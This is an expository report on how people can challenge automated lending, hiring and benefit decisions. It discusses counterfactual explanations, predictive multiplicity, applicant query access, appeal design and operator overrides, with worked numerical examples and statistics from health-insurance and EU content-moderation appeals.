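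A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the application that would have changed the decision. Software tries out altered versions and picks one that is close to the original but gets the opposite result, which it can do without access to the model's inner workings. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 800 of 1,000 German loan records and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. Two nearly identical applications should get the same decision, so the model is presumably wrong about one of them. But it may be wrong about the larger loan. In an example they construct, an applicant whose true chance of repaying is 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and a neighbour whose true chance is 0.26 gets 0.52. With a cut-off of 0.50, the lender refuses the first and approves the second, and its only mistake is the approval. (The German model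 was right 68 per cent of the time, when approving everyone would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. It illustrates how such conflicts arise, and gives no idea how often a competent lender's model produces them.)

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, estimates how each feature affects the model's score for cases close to one person's. It generates many altered versions of the application, records the model's score for each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The formula gives each feature a weight, which is positive if a higher value tends to raise the score. For the same German applicant, LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight, so asking for more money improved her chances. If the line fits the model closely enough and larger loans really are riskier, some of the model's estimates for applicants like her must be wrong, but they can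 still fall on the right side of the cut-off. For example, the true chance of repaying might rise from 0.55 to 0.65 across a group of similar applicants, while the model's estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.70. The model has the trend backwards, but with a cut-off of 0.50 the lender rightly approves all of them.

An anchor is a short rule that practically settles the model's decision for applicants near the person's case, whatever their other features. For one refused applicant in the German data, the anchor combined the state of the current account with a loan period above 31.5 months, and the model refused all 83 people in its training data who met both conditions. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this anchor with a rule of thumb that people with a certain level of savings deserve even a long loan. Ten of the training cases satisfied both rules, so if the rule of thumb is right, the model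 misjudged people like them. An applicant who has such savings could also argue that her own refusal was wrong, but her argument would depend on the rule of thumb, and she would have to show that it has no exceptions. Most such rules do have exceptions; for example, a high salary does not make up for very large debts.

A reviewer can accept all of this and uphold the refusal, because almost every model makes some mistakes. But these explanations may still meet the triggering standard, because it is strange enough to justify a second look when a refused loan would have been approved if it were larger.

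### When an explanation exposes discrimination

Counterfactuals are more useful for challenging discrimination. If the lender would have approved the same application from someone of another race, the applicant does not need to show that she would have repaid, because the lender was not allowed to consider her race. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical grounds aside, so their scepticism about explanations does not apply here.

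But she has to obtain the right counterfactual, and many can be true at once. The lender might have approved her if she had a higher income, if she had fewer debts or if she were white, and a lender that chooses which of these to tell her has an obvious reason to choose income. Huang and Grote argue that she should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves a forbidden feature, even if a smaller change to another feature would also have got her the loan.

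A decision may also change only when several features change together. A model might reject a candidate, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. Three features with two values each give seven combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023. If a model never receives an applicant's race, changing race in these tests will not change its decision, even if the model relies on postcodes that stand in for race.

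Some counterfactuals need supporting facts to overturn a decision. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and employers rejected him based on personality tests. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would help him, but he would also have to establish that his disorder lowered the score and did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another candidate with the same counterfactual might have none.

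### Wrong entries in the record

An applicant whose file misstates her details has the most straightforward case. She has to prove that an entry is wrong and that the lender's model would have approved her with the correct one. Suppose the cut-off for approval is 0.50, her score is 0.44, and her file lists a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. If removing the debt raises her score to 0.56, the lender should reverse the refusal. If it raises her score only to 0.47, the error did not affect the result.

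Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such an error makes the decision epistemically wrong, assuming the model decides correctly when given the right data. That is a large assumption, but the lender is in a weak position to dispute it, because denying that the corrected score is reliable would cast doubt on the model it uses for everybody else.

Errors can enter the data when someone types it in, when systems exchange it, or when a lender gathers public records. An applicant may have changed jobs since the last update, or her credit history may list the same loan twice. Some entries, such as a self-employed person's monthly income, are uncertain without being plainly wrong, and the applicant and lender may disagree about which figure to use.

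An explanation reveals an error of this kind only by luck. If the bank tells Huang and Grote's mortgage applicant that it would have approved her with a debt-to-income ratio below 40 per cent, and she knows hers is 32, she will realise that her file is wrong. If it tells her instead that a larger deposit would have been enough, she will not find out about the error.

### Facts the model never saw

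Sometimes the file is accurate but leaves out something important. If a detection program flags a student's work as cheating, she can produce her drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. A loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if taking it into account would move the probability of repayment across the cut-off. The applicant can then accept that the lender read the form correctly but argue that its decision was wrong.

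This follows the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues add a theorem that a lender that estimates probabilities perfectly will, on average, make no more wrong decisions with extra evidence than without it. If wrong decisions are simply counted, this holds in general only if the lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, a cut-off of 0.50.

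Lenders usually want better than even odds of repayment, because a default costs them more than a missed customer. Suppose a lender with a cut-off of 0.90 has 1,000 applicants who look identical, of whom 945 would repay. It approves them all, and 55 default. If new evidence had shown that 500 were certain to repay and the other 500 each had a 0.89 chance, the lender would have refused the second group, including 445 people who would have repaid. This is still a better result by the lender's own standard, since a cut-off of 0.90 implies that one default is as bad as nine wrongful refusals, and avoiding 55 defaults therefore outweighs 445 wrongful refusals (55 × 9 = 495). Extra evidence therefore serves the lender's aims but does not always reduce wrongful refusals.

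An individual applicant has less to fear because she chooses what evidence to submit. But a lender may give that evidence less weight for the same reason, and ask what she left out.

The lender's system cannot rescore an application with "signed job contract" added, so the applicant has to explain why the contract raises her chance of repaying enough to change the decision. This usually ends in negotiation. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should be most willing to listen when their model predicts poorly or its prediction for the person is especially uncertain, which seems right. For some errors, no evidence exists at the time of the decision. For example, nobody could have shown that an applicant would later win the lottery and repay.

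### Equally good models that disagree

A developer training a model makes some choices for good reasons, such as the type of model, and others by convention or at random, such as the seed, a number that fixes the random steps in training. A different seed might have produced a model that predicts repayment equally well overall but gives some applicants a different result. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. They call a collection of equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

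Freiesleben and colleagues ask that the models be about as accurate as the lender's own and come from the same data and selection process, so that the lender cannot dismiss them as models it would never have used.

Suppose the lender trains 20 such models, and 7 approve the applicant while 13 refuse her. The estimated lower bound on the chance of error is the smaller of the two shares:

min(7/20, 13/20) = 0.35

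If her features warrant approval, the 13 models that refuse her are wrong, and a model picked at random errs with probability 0.65. If they warrant refusal, the 7 that approve her are wrong, and the probability is 0.35. So the chance of error is at least 0.35, whichever decision is correct. This lower bound is highest, at 0.50, when the models split evenly.

The result is the chance that a model drawn at random from this process misjudges the applicant, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. The lender has already drawn its model, and that model refused her. If refusal was correct, the seven models that disagreed are the mistaken ones. Estimating the chance that this refusal was wrong would also require knowing how likely approval was to be right to begin with, which cannot be found by counting models. The applicant can fairly argue that the lender's method is unreliable for her, but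 not that it has a 35 per cent chance of having got her case wrong.

The bound also assumes that her record is correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model to the other 19. Twenty models are a small sample, so the true minority share could easily be a quarter or nearly a half. If all 20 models result in a refusal, the bound is zero, but the refusal could still be wrong because they were all trained on the same past loans and may share the same error.

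One objection is that models will disagree in this way about people near any cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.50 and the 20 models score an applicant between 0.47 and 0.52, small differences in score determine which models approve her. Another applicant might get scores from 0.15 to 0.85. Both can get 7 approvals and 13 refusals, and the formula gives 0.35 for both because it uses only the decisions, not the scores. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge the two situations but treat both as improving the applicant's prospects.

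The two applicants deserve different treatment. All the models score the first as a borderline risk. A lender expects to gain almost nothing by refusing her, while she loses a loan, so there is some case for leniency. But a lender that approved everyone in her position would have a lower cut-off, with a new set of borderline applicants just beneath it. The models' scores for the second applicant are inconsistent, so the lender has little basis for any decision until it learns more about her. An applicant should therefore ask for the spread of the scores as well as the count.

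It is also unclear how common severe disagreement between models is. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied models that predict whether prison inmates will reoffend. They found many models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, but these models agreed about individuals far more often than in the theoretical worst case. Lending data may behave differently, but the finding is a reason not to assume that similarly accurate models would disagree about every refused application.

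For the inmates whose scores did conflict, Singh and Castillo found it effective to assign each person the lowest risk any model gave them. A lender could likewise use each applicant's best score, although it would have to accept some more defaults.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) argues that reporting such conflicts could help developers comply with the AI Act's accuracy provisions, and proposes measures that identify the people affected. An operator who makes the final decision may or may not correct for the arbitrariness of the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that earlier research generally did not test whether operators do so.

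### Letting the applicant test the model

An applicant who suspects that a particular factor affected the decision could test this if the lender let her change her application and see the new result. Huang and Grote propose letting her choose a limited number of these what-if queries. This would stop the lender from selecting only harmless explanations and let her use knowledge that only she has. Someone in Behm's position could try changing his test score, then his race, then both.

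Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes that a person have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access. She could then submit up to 50 altered applications and see the score, an uncertainty range and her ranking among applicants for each one, but not the model's internals. The organisation would have to run the queries on the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour her.

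Under Stewart's proposal, she would have grounds for appeal if a change that should be irrelevant

- turned a refusal into an approval
- moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points
- moved it by more than 5 points when she was within 10 points of the cut-off
- formed part of a pattern of at least three changes that suggested a known kind of discrimination.

The organisation would then have to justify the difference, and if it could, the decision would stand. Stewart offers the numbers as adjustable starting points. The 15-point threshold rests partly on informal tests in which equivalent inputs shifted rankings by 2 to 5 points.

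In Stewart's worked example, a hiring system scores Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, at 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, which is good evidence that the system penalises age. Replacing the older technologies on her CV with newer ones raises it to 0.69, but that is much weaker evidence, because an employer may legitimately want the newer skills. Stewart accepts that people will often dispute whether two inputs are equivalent, and leaves the question to whoever hears the appeal.

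Some what-if queries are stronger tests of a decision than others. If an applicant enters the correct figure for a debt and the refusal becomes an approval, she has epistemic grounds to overturn the decision. If she instead changes her loan amount by a few euros and the result flips, she has found the same nearby error that a counterfactual would have shown her. She cannot enter a fact for which the system has no field, and she learns nothing about the other 19 models by querying one.

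Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among resolved cases, challengers with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference. Stewart acknowledges that these figures are weak evidence that access causes success, because lawyers choose cases they can prove and challengers with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. One person coded all the cases, and some totals differ between tables. Borderline cases counted as having partial access if the challengers could state a specific, testable claim, which is also a sign of a strong case.

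### Gaming, copying, secrets and cost

Lenders have reason to worry that applicants will use queries to game the system. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to do this, so it could deepen inequality. The simplest kind of gaming takes few queries. An applicant who wants to find the lowest of 1,000 possible incomes that would get her approved can halve the range with each query and find it in about ten, without understanding the rest of the model. Stewart's reply that 50 queries explore less than 1 per cent of the possible inputs does not address this. Checking what applicants claim is a better defence, because someone who has to produce pay slips gains little from knowing the required income.

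The query limit works better against copying. Fifty results are unlikely to be enough to rebuild a model with dozens of inputs, although this is Stewart's own calculation and not an independent test result. People could pool their results, however, and in the lending example 2,400 refused applicants with 50 queries each could gather 120,000. Stewart would monitor for coordinated queries and suggests a cap of ten queries a month across all of a person's applications, which is hard to reconcile with allowing 50 for a single decision. Limits also protect the people in the training data, because answers to enough queries can reveal sensitive information. But the fewer queries the lender allows, the less likely the applicant is to find what she needs.

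Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to letting applicants query a model than to disclosing the model itself, since applicants see only the results. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that queries may still expose some proprietary information. But they reply that the right to contest could become meaningless without this access, and that an organisation unable to support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision. They add that the GDPR arguably covers this access already.

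An organisation such as a lender could also cheat by programming its system to behave well when it detects a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes that regulators test systems unannounced, with penalties for organisations that treat test queries differently from real applications.

On cost, Stewart cites disputes over American credit reports. About 4 per cent of credit-active consumers dispute theirs each year, at an estimated $5 to $10 per dispute. At that rate, 96 of the 2,400 refused applicants would ask for access. The real number would probably be higher, because people whom a lender has just refused have more reason to complain than consumers in general. Many applicants will not know which of their circumstances matter, and Huang and Grote suggest giving them case workers who know the law, the statistics and earlier disputes. Case workers cost far more than queries,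 but without them queries will mostly help people who already understand credit scoring. To report predictive multiplicity, the lender must train and check several models, but it can use the same set for every applicant.

### Whose standards the evidence applies

Except for evidence of discrimination, all the evidence described here is used to argue that a decision was wrong by the lender's own standards. The applicant argues that she would repay, or that her true chance of repaying is above the lender's cut-off. If her chance really is 0.48 and the cut-off is 0.50, she has no such argument, even if she believes a fair lender would accept 0.45. A student who used AI in an exam and thinks schools should allow it is in the same position, because the school has judged her correctly by a rule she rejects.

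The data may also reflect past injustice. If a group repays less often because employers have underpaid its members, an accurate model will refuse more of them, and each refusal may be correct on the evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise the problem and leave it to research on fairness.

The approach works best when both sides want the right answer. A bank profits when a borrower repays, so it has some reason to listen to her. But it may also fear that admitting a mistake would create liability or damage trust, and then the outcome depends heavily on who weighs the evidence.

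### A checklist for a refused applicant

The order below puts cheap and strong evidence first. Some lenders will not provide everything on the list.

1. Ask for the data the lender used and check every entry, including any it obtained from other companies.
2. If an entry is wrong, send proof and ask the lender to rerun the application on the same version of the model. If the result changes, ask for a reversal and not merely a correction.
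3. Send any important facts that the form did not ask for, and explain how each one makes repayment more likely.
4. Ask whether the result would change with a different age, sex or race, alone or in combination, and whether the model uses your postcode.
5. Ask how close your score was to the cut-off. If the lender has trained comparable models, ask how many would have approved you and how widely their scores varied.
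6. If an explanation makes no sense, such as a larger loan being easier to get, use it to request a review. Do not rely on it to win one.
7. If the record is right, nothing is missing and the models agree, decide whether to improve your finances and reapply or to challenge the lender's rules themselves, which takes a different kind of case.

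## How appeals are reviewed and what they achieve

A refused applicant who has collected her evidence must put it to someone who can change the decision. Governments have run such appeals for much longer than online platforms. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, therefore use Australian administrative law, under which people challenge government decisions, as a model for appeals against algorithms. They compiled their list of its features informally, from the lead author's legal training and government work, so it is a guide to the choices in designing an appeal but doesn't show which work best. A lender that sets up an appeal faces most of the same choices.

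### Notice and filing

Good practice in Australia is to warn a person before making an adverse decision and let her respond. A lender could send a provisional refusal and allow a week for corrections, which would combine this practice with Huang and Grote's proposal to let applicants check their records. But the extra week would delay every refusal, including the 1,700 correct ones in the lending example.

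Once the decision is final, the notice should explain how to start a review. Lyons and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 users of social media platforms, most of which allowed appeals against content removal. 230 users had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some who appealed had received no instructions, no reply or no decision. Others hadn't appealed because they didn't know how or expected no answer. A platform that ignores appeals therefore also discourages later ones, which will make its appeal figures look better.

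The applicant also needs enough information to write an appeal. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a statistical system to rate its teachers and dismissed some of them based on their ratings. The company behind the system kept its source code and method secret. Lyons and colleagues report that twelve teachers and their union sued, and the court accepted that teachers couldn't meaningfully challenge a rating without that information.

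A lender can require a form with documents attached, or it can accept a phone call from someone who thinks the refusal is wrong. The form gives the reviewer evidence to assess and deters hopeless appeals. A phone call is easier for people who write badly or have little time, but it works only if the employee who answers records what the caller says.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers what they would need to contest an algorithmic decision. They based the interviews on a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not deployed, to help officials decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate. Each person read a mock letter from their own city that accused them of renting illegally, mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and gave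 them six weeks to object by phone. The interviewees wanted to work out with the authority what had happened, which a phone number might allow. They also wanted support in contesting the accusation and to know who was responsible for it, which a phone number doesn't provide.

### Why an explanation and a human reviewer may not be enough

Most of the people in that study were well educated, and several worked with AI. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied people with far less power. They interviewed people seeking land or housing in a mostly rural area near Chennai, India, and people seeking affordable housing in and around Boston. They also interviewed administrators and the charity workers, case managers and lawyers who helped these people.

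People turned down by the authorities needed to know why, but an explanation alone didn't enable them to contest the decision. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of the study, lists fear of contesting and lack of legal knowledge among the obstacles. Neither place in the study used algorithms for these decisions, so applicants were already dealing with people, yet they still struggled to get decisions changed.

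People were able to contest decisions mostly because helpers supported them throughout the application, not only after a refusal. Karusala and colleagues compare this support to "accompaniment", an idea from community health care in which the helper stays with a task until the person being helped considers it finished. They conclude that organisations that automate such decisions should take on more of the work of preventing refusals and supporting challenges.

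Interviews like these can't show how many more appeals would succeed with such help, and open-ended help is expensive. The study also involved no algorithms, so it describes the conditions into which authorities would introduce them and doesn't measure their effect. Even so, it gives strong reason to doubt that a better refusal letter alone will lead people who now stay silent to appeal. Huang and Grote's proposal to provide case workers fits these findings better than most technical proposals.

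### Whether the decision stands during the appeal

If the decision takes effect at once, a person can win her appeal and still suffer most of the harm. Someone whose home care stops for three months can't use the missed hours later. American Medicaid rules therefore generally keep existing benefits going if the recipient asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, although the state may try to recover the cost of those benefits if she loses.

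Suspension also changes who suffers from delay. An agency that must keep paying during an appeal has a reason to decide quickly, while one that has already stopped paying saves money every week the appeal takes. But automatic suspension invites appeals from people who only want to gain time, and it can endanger others, for example if a platform has to keep a threat online until it is reviewed. A sensible compromise is to suspend decisions that take away something a person already has, except when suspension would endanger others.

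A lender that refuses a loan has no action to pause during an appeal, but it can keep the application and the quoted interest rate open so that the applicant gets the loan she asked for if she wins.

### Who reviews the case

The officer who made the decision knows the file and can correct an obvious slip in minutes, but she has to admit her own mistake. A colleague has less reason to defend the decision but works for the same managers. An outside reviewer is more independent but slower and more expensive. A lender could let the first officer correct clerical errors and send all other appeals to someone who had no part in the refusal.

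Software could also do the review. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) discusses this option alongside the drawbacks of human review, which can be biased, slow, costly and hard to provide at scale. But if the same model does the review, it may return the same answer. Rerunning it makes sense when the applicant has corrected an entry, but is pointless when she argues that the model misjudges people like her.

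People subject to automated decisions generally prefer a human reviewer. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that this is because people want control over the outcome and expect a person to be easier to influence than a program. In their online study, the preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. If human reviewers are easier to influence, human review will probably help articulate and confident applicants more than others.

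The human's role also matters. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) showed 223 people a scenario about illegal holiday rentals. In one version, an AI system decided alone whether to send a warning letter. In the other, it flagged properties, and a civil servant evaluated the result and made the decision. Participants rated goodwill on a scale from −3 to +3, giving the system alone an average of −1.68 and the system with the civil servant −0.49. They also rated the combination as more competent and, in an exploratory analysis, more principled.

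The civil servant improved the rating for goodwill, but it was still not positive. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that people resent having no alternative to a public authority, or found the warning too harsh. Ratings of competence and principle predicted whether participants thought the process was fair, but ratings of goodwill did not after accounting for the other two. A friendly reviewer who doesn't understand the case may therefore do little to make people feel the process is fair.

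*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment about lending, found no significant benefit from adding a human. The human in that experiment only supervised cases in which the AI system's output was uncertain. In the later study the human made the final decision, which may explain the difference, but the researchers also changed the setting and how they measured people's views. Participants in both studies judged imaginary cases. The later study is only indirect evidence about appeals because it concerned the original decision. It also isn't independent of the study of people's needs, because its scenarios drew on the same 21 interviews.

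### A fresh look or a check of the record

In Australia, a reviewer conducting a merits review looks at the facts, law and policy, and can replace the decision with a new one. A court conducting judicial review considers only whether the official decided lawfully. It can't make the decision itself, but it can order the official to decide again.

A lender has a similar choice between checking the record and deciding the application afresh. Reviewers who only check the record ask whether the entries were right, whether the correct version of the model produced the score, and whether the officer followed the rules. This is quick, and two reviewers will usually agree. But it doesn't help an applicant who has since signed a contract for a better-paid job, because the lender made no mistake with the information it had. Only a fresh review, in which the reviewer asks whether to grant the loan on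 all the evidence now available, can help her.

Reconsidering a case from scratch takes longer and gives the reviewer more discretion. It can also reveal new reasons to refuse or to reduce what the person already receives. Organisations that want people to appeal should promise that appealing won't leave anyone worse off, except perhaps in cases of fraud.

If a reviewer can only send the case back, the applicant gains little if the lender then reruns the same data. The reviewer should at least be able to order the lender to leave out an input it used in error.

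### Reasons and further appeal

Australian officials must sometimes give a statement of reasons that covers the important facts, the evidence for them and the grounds for the decision. A lender that rejects an appeal can give the same kind of explanation in a few lines. It could say, for example, that it removed the disputed debt and reran the application, but the new score of 0.47 was still below the cut-off of 0.50. The applicant would then know that the lender had dealt with her point and that another appeal on the same ground would fail.

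A further appeal to someone outside the organisation guards against reviewers who protect their colleagues, but it takes time, and people drop out at each stage. Medicare Advantage, American public health insurance run by private insurers, deals with this by making one stage automatic. If the insurer upholds its own refusal of a treatment or misses its deadline, it must forward the case to an independent reviewer. This seems the best available way to deal with people dropping out, though someone must still file the first appeal.

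### What applicants value in an appeal

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether people want appeals only to get mistakes corrected. If they do, employers and lenders might expect them to stop caring about appeals once a system makes few mistakes. In this conjoint experiment, 1,919 job seekers in the United States each saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The researchers randomly varied six features, including who decided, whether a human would review a rejection, and whether the system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The choices show how much weight people give to each feature.

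| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The employer explains the decision | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

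An appeal counted for about as much in a system that wrongly rejected 30 per cent as in one that wrongly rejected 10 per cent. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction, a limit they had set in advance. If people valued appeals only for correcting errors, an appeal should have counted for more in the system with more wrongful rejections.

Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that people value appeals partly as a mark of respect. They also acknowledge that job seekers may doubt that appeals work in a system that errs often, which would cancel out the greater need for them. The choices were hypothetical and the appeals were free, whereas a real appeal takes effort and may fail. The experiment is good evidence that people want the right to appeal, but it provides little evidence about how many would use it.

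Wang and colleagues cite older research in which people judged a process fairer if they had a say, even when it came too late to affect the decision. A company could therefore please its applicants with an appeal process that corrects almost nothing, and satisfaction surveys wouldn't reveal this. People also placed a low value on the audit, although an audit can detect disparities between groups that a single appeal can't.

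Who reviews an appeal may also matter less than the human's role in the first decision. Wang and colleagues cite another study, by Lyons and others, in which refused borrowers cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out. For a lender with a limited budget, this suggests hiring enough reviewers to answer quickly before paying for more eminent ones.

### Health-insurance refusals in the United States

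Medicare Advantage insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment. In 2023 they fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for approval, 6.4 per cent of the total, according to the health-policy organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those.

Appeal results alone do not show that about four in five refusals were wrong. A lawsuit that patients' families filed against the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 relies on a similar inference. The complaint alleges that nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, has an error rate of 90 per cent, based on patients winning more than 90 per cent of appeals. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies using the program to decide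 on coverage.

People with strong cases, persistent doctors or a lot to lose are more likely to appeal, so those who appeal aren't a random sample. In the 2023 figures, insurers reversed 9.6 per cent of all refusals on appeal (0.117 × 0.817) and upheld 2.1 per cent. Nobody reviewed the other 88.3 per cent. Even if every ruling on appeal was correct, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 10 per cent, if all the uncontested ones were right, to about 98 per cent, if all of them were wrong.

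Finding the real error rate requires examining refusals that nobody contested. For a 2022 report, inspectors at the US Department of Health and Human Services took a random sample of refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13 per cent of the refused requests for approval met Medicare's coverage rules. The year and the definition of an error differ from KFF's, but the result is much nearer to 10 per cent than to 80.

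An appeal can reverse a decision that was right on the evidence available at the time. For example, a doctor may have left a test result out of the original request and sent it in with the appeal. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the refusal would have been epistemically correct until the new evidence arrived.

An insurer that reverses four-fifths of appeals can still leave nine in ten of its refusals in force, because few patients appeal, and it saves the cost of any treatment it wrongly refused the rest. The figures also don't separate refusals that followed an algorithm's recommendation from those that a clinician reached alone, so they don't show whether software makes insurers refuse more often or decide less accurately.

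### Content moderation in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people two ways to challenge a platform that has removed their post or suspended their account. Under Article 20, all but small platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and may not use software alone to decide them. Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Users pay little or nothing and the platform normally bears the cost, but the body can't impose its decision on the platform.

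According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. Platforms report billions of moderation decisions to the EU's public database, so the disputes come from a tiny and unusually determined minority of users. The overturn rate also depends on how the bodies treat a platform that doesn't cooperate. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, finds for the user by default if the platform fails to supply the disputed content, which is a fair penalty for not responding but doesn't show that the moderator was wrong.

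The 52 per cent figure combines automated and human decisions. Platforms must tell users whether they used automated means to reach a decision, so in principle someone could compare how often each kind is overturned on appeal. The result would need careful interpretation, because platforms tend to automate the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people.

### What appeals do to the lending example

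Suppose that, in the lending example, 10 per cent of wrongly refused people in group A appeal and 5 per cent in group B do, that nobody else appeals, and that 80 per cent of appeals succeed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 400 | 300 |
| Appeals | 40 | 15 |
| Refusals reversed | 32 | 12 |
| Wrongful refusals that remain | 368 | 288 |
| Remaining per 100 applicants | 4.6 | 14.4 |

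Four in five appeals to the lender succeed, but they have corrected 44 of 700 wrongful refusals, or about 6 per cent. Appeals have also slightly widened the disparity between the groups, because they corrected a larger share of the wrongful refusals in A, which the lender had treated better. Applicants in B are now about 3.1 times as likely as those in A to be left with a wrongful refusal, up from 3.0.

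Equal appeal rates would not remove the disparity. If 10 per cent of those wrongly refused in B had also appealed, the lender would have reversed 24 refusals there, and the ratio would have stayed at 3.0. To bring B down to A's 4.6 per 100, the lender would have to reverse 208 of B's 300 wrongful refusals. At the same success rate, 260 people, or 87 per cent of those wrongly refused, would have to appeal.

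The example also shows that the success rate is a poor measure of the system's accuracy. If another 100 people whom the lender rightly refused also appeal and lose, the success rate falls from 80 to 28 per cent (44 of 155), although the lender has made the same mistakes and corrected the same number of them.

A lender can reach people who don't appeal by reviewing some refusals without being asked. If it chose 10 per cent of all refusals at random, it would review 160 in A and 80 in B. On average these would include 40 and 30 wrongful ones, and if reviewers again caught 80 per cent, they would reverse 32 and 24. At an hour each, the lender would spend 240 hours to correct 56 refusals, compared with 55 hours to correct 44 through appeals. Appeals take less time per correction because applicants help find the mistakes. But random review doesn't favour the group that complains more, and it lets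 the lender estimate its error rate among all refusals.

### Signs that an appeal process is failing

An applicant can spot a cursory review most easily when the reply copies the reasons for the original decision. If she sent a lender proof that a debt wasn't hers and the reply repeats the refusal without mentioning that proof, the reviewer probably didn't read it. The lender may have good reason to use standard wording for the law and the deadlines, but the part about her evidence should be specific to her case.

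A reviewer who never reverses a decision may simply have had weak cases, so her record is hard to judge from a few appeals. If one appeal in ten deserves to succeed, a careful reviewer has about a 35 per cent chance of finding none in her first ten, but only about half a per cent chance of finding none in fifty. After fifty appeals without a reversal, her manager should give a colleague some of the same files and compare the results. She may be deferring to the automated score, or she may lack the time or authority to do anything else.

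Missed deadlines do the most damage when the decision stays in force during the appeal. Average closing times can hide them, because appeals that are still open aren't counted. A lender could answer the easy appeals within a week, leave the difficult ones open indefinitely, and still report a short average. It should also publish how many appeals are still open and how long they have been open.

The last sign is that the same error returns. A lender may delete a stranger's debt from an applicant's file, grant the loan and close the appeal, but then the credit agency's next update puts the debt back. The applicant has to prove the mistake again when she applies for a mortgage. A reviewer who finds a wrong entry should therefore have it corrected at its source, and should record the cause so that someone can notice if it also appears in other people's appeals.

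## How an operator overrides an output

Appeals leave most wrongful refusals in place because few people file them. An operator sees the output before the applicant hears the decision, and she can override it if she thinks it is wrong. A loan officer who reviewed the 2,400 refusals in the lending example could in principle find all 700 wrongful ones, including those of people who would never have appealed. Whether she improves on the system depends on what she can learn about each applicant and on whether her employer lets her act on it.

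### What a working override needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. Four of its conditions for overriding an output come from research by Sterz and colleagues: the operator needs a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, the authority to depart from it, and the intention to protect the people it affects. The EDPS adds time, training and freedom from punishment. The legal tests of meaningful review include some of the same conditions, but an operator can meet those tests on paper and still be unable to change anything.

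An operator has to override an output before it takes effect. If a lender's software emails a refusal as soon as it calculates the score, the loan officer can only reopen the case, and by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere. The lender could hold refusals for a day, but that helps only if the staff can review them in that time. At five minutes each, 2,400 refusals take 200 hours. Five minutes is enough to compare a pay slip with the recorded income, but hardly enough to phone an employer.

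The operator also needs information that the model lacks. If she sees only the score and the form it is based on, she can do little more than weigh the same facts differently. She also needs to be able to recognise the cases the model handles badly, and the EDPS recommends training operators on examples of the system's failures. Explanations of the output help less reliably. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, some with a computer's recommendation. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose worse treatments.

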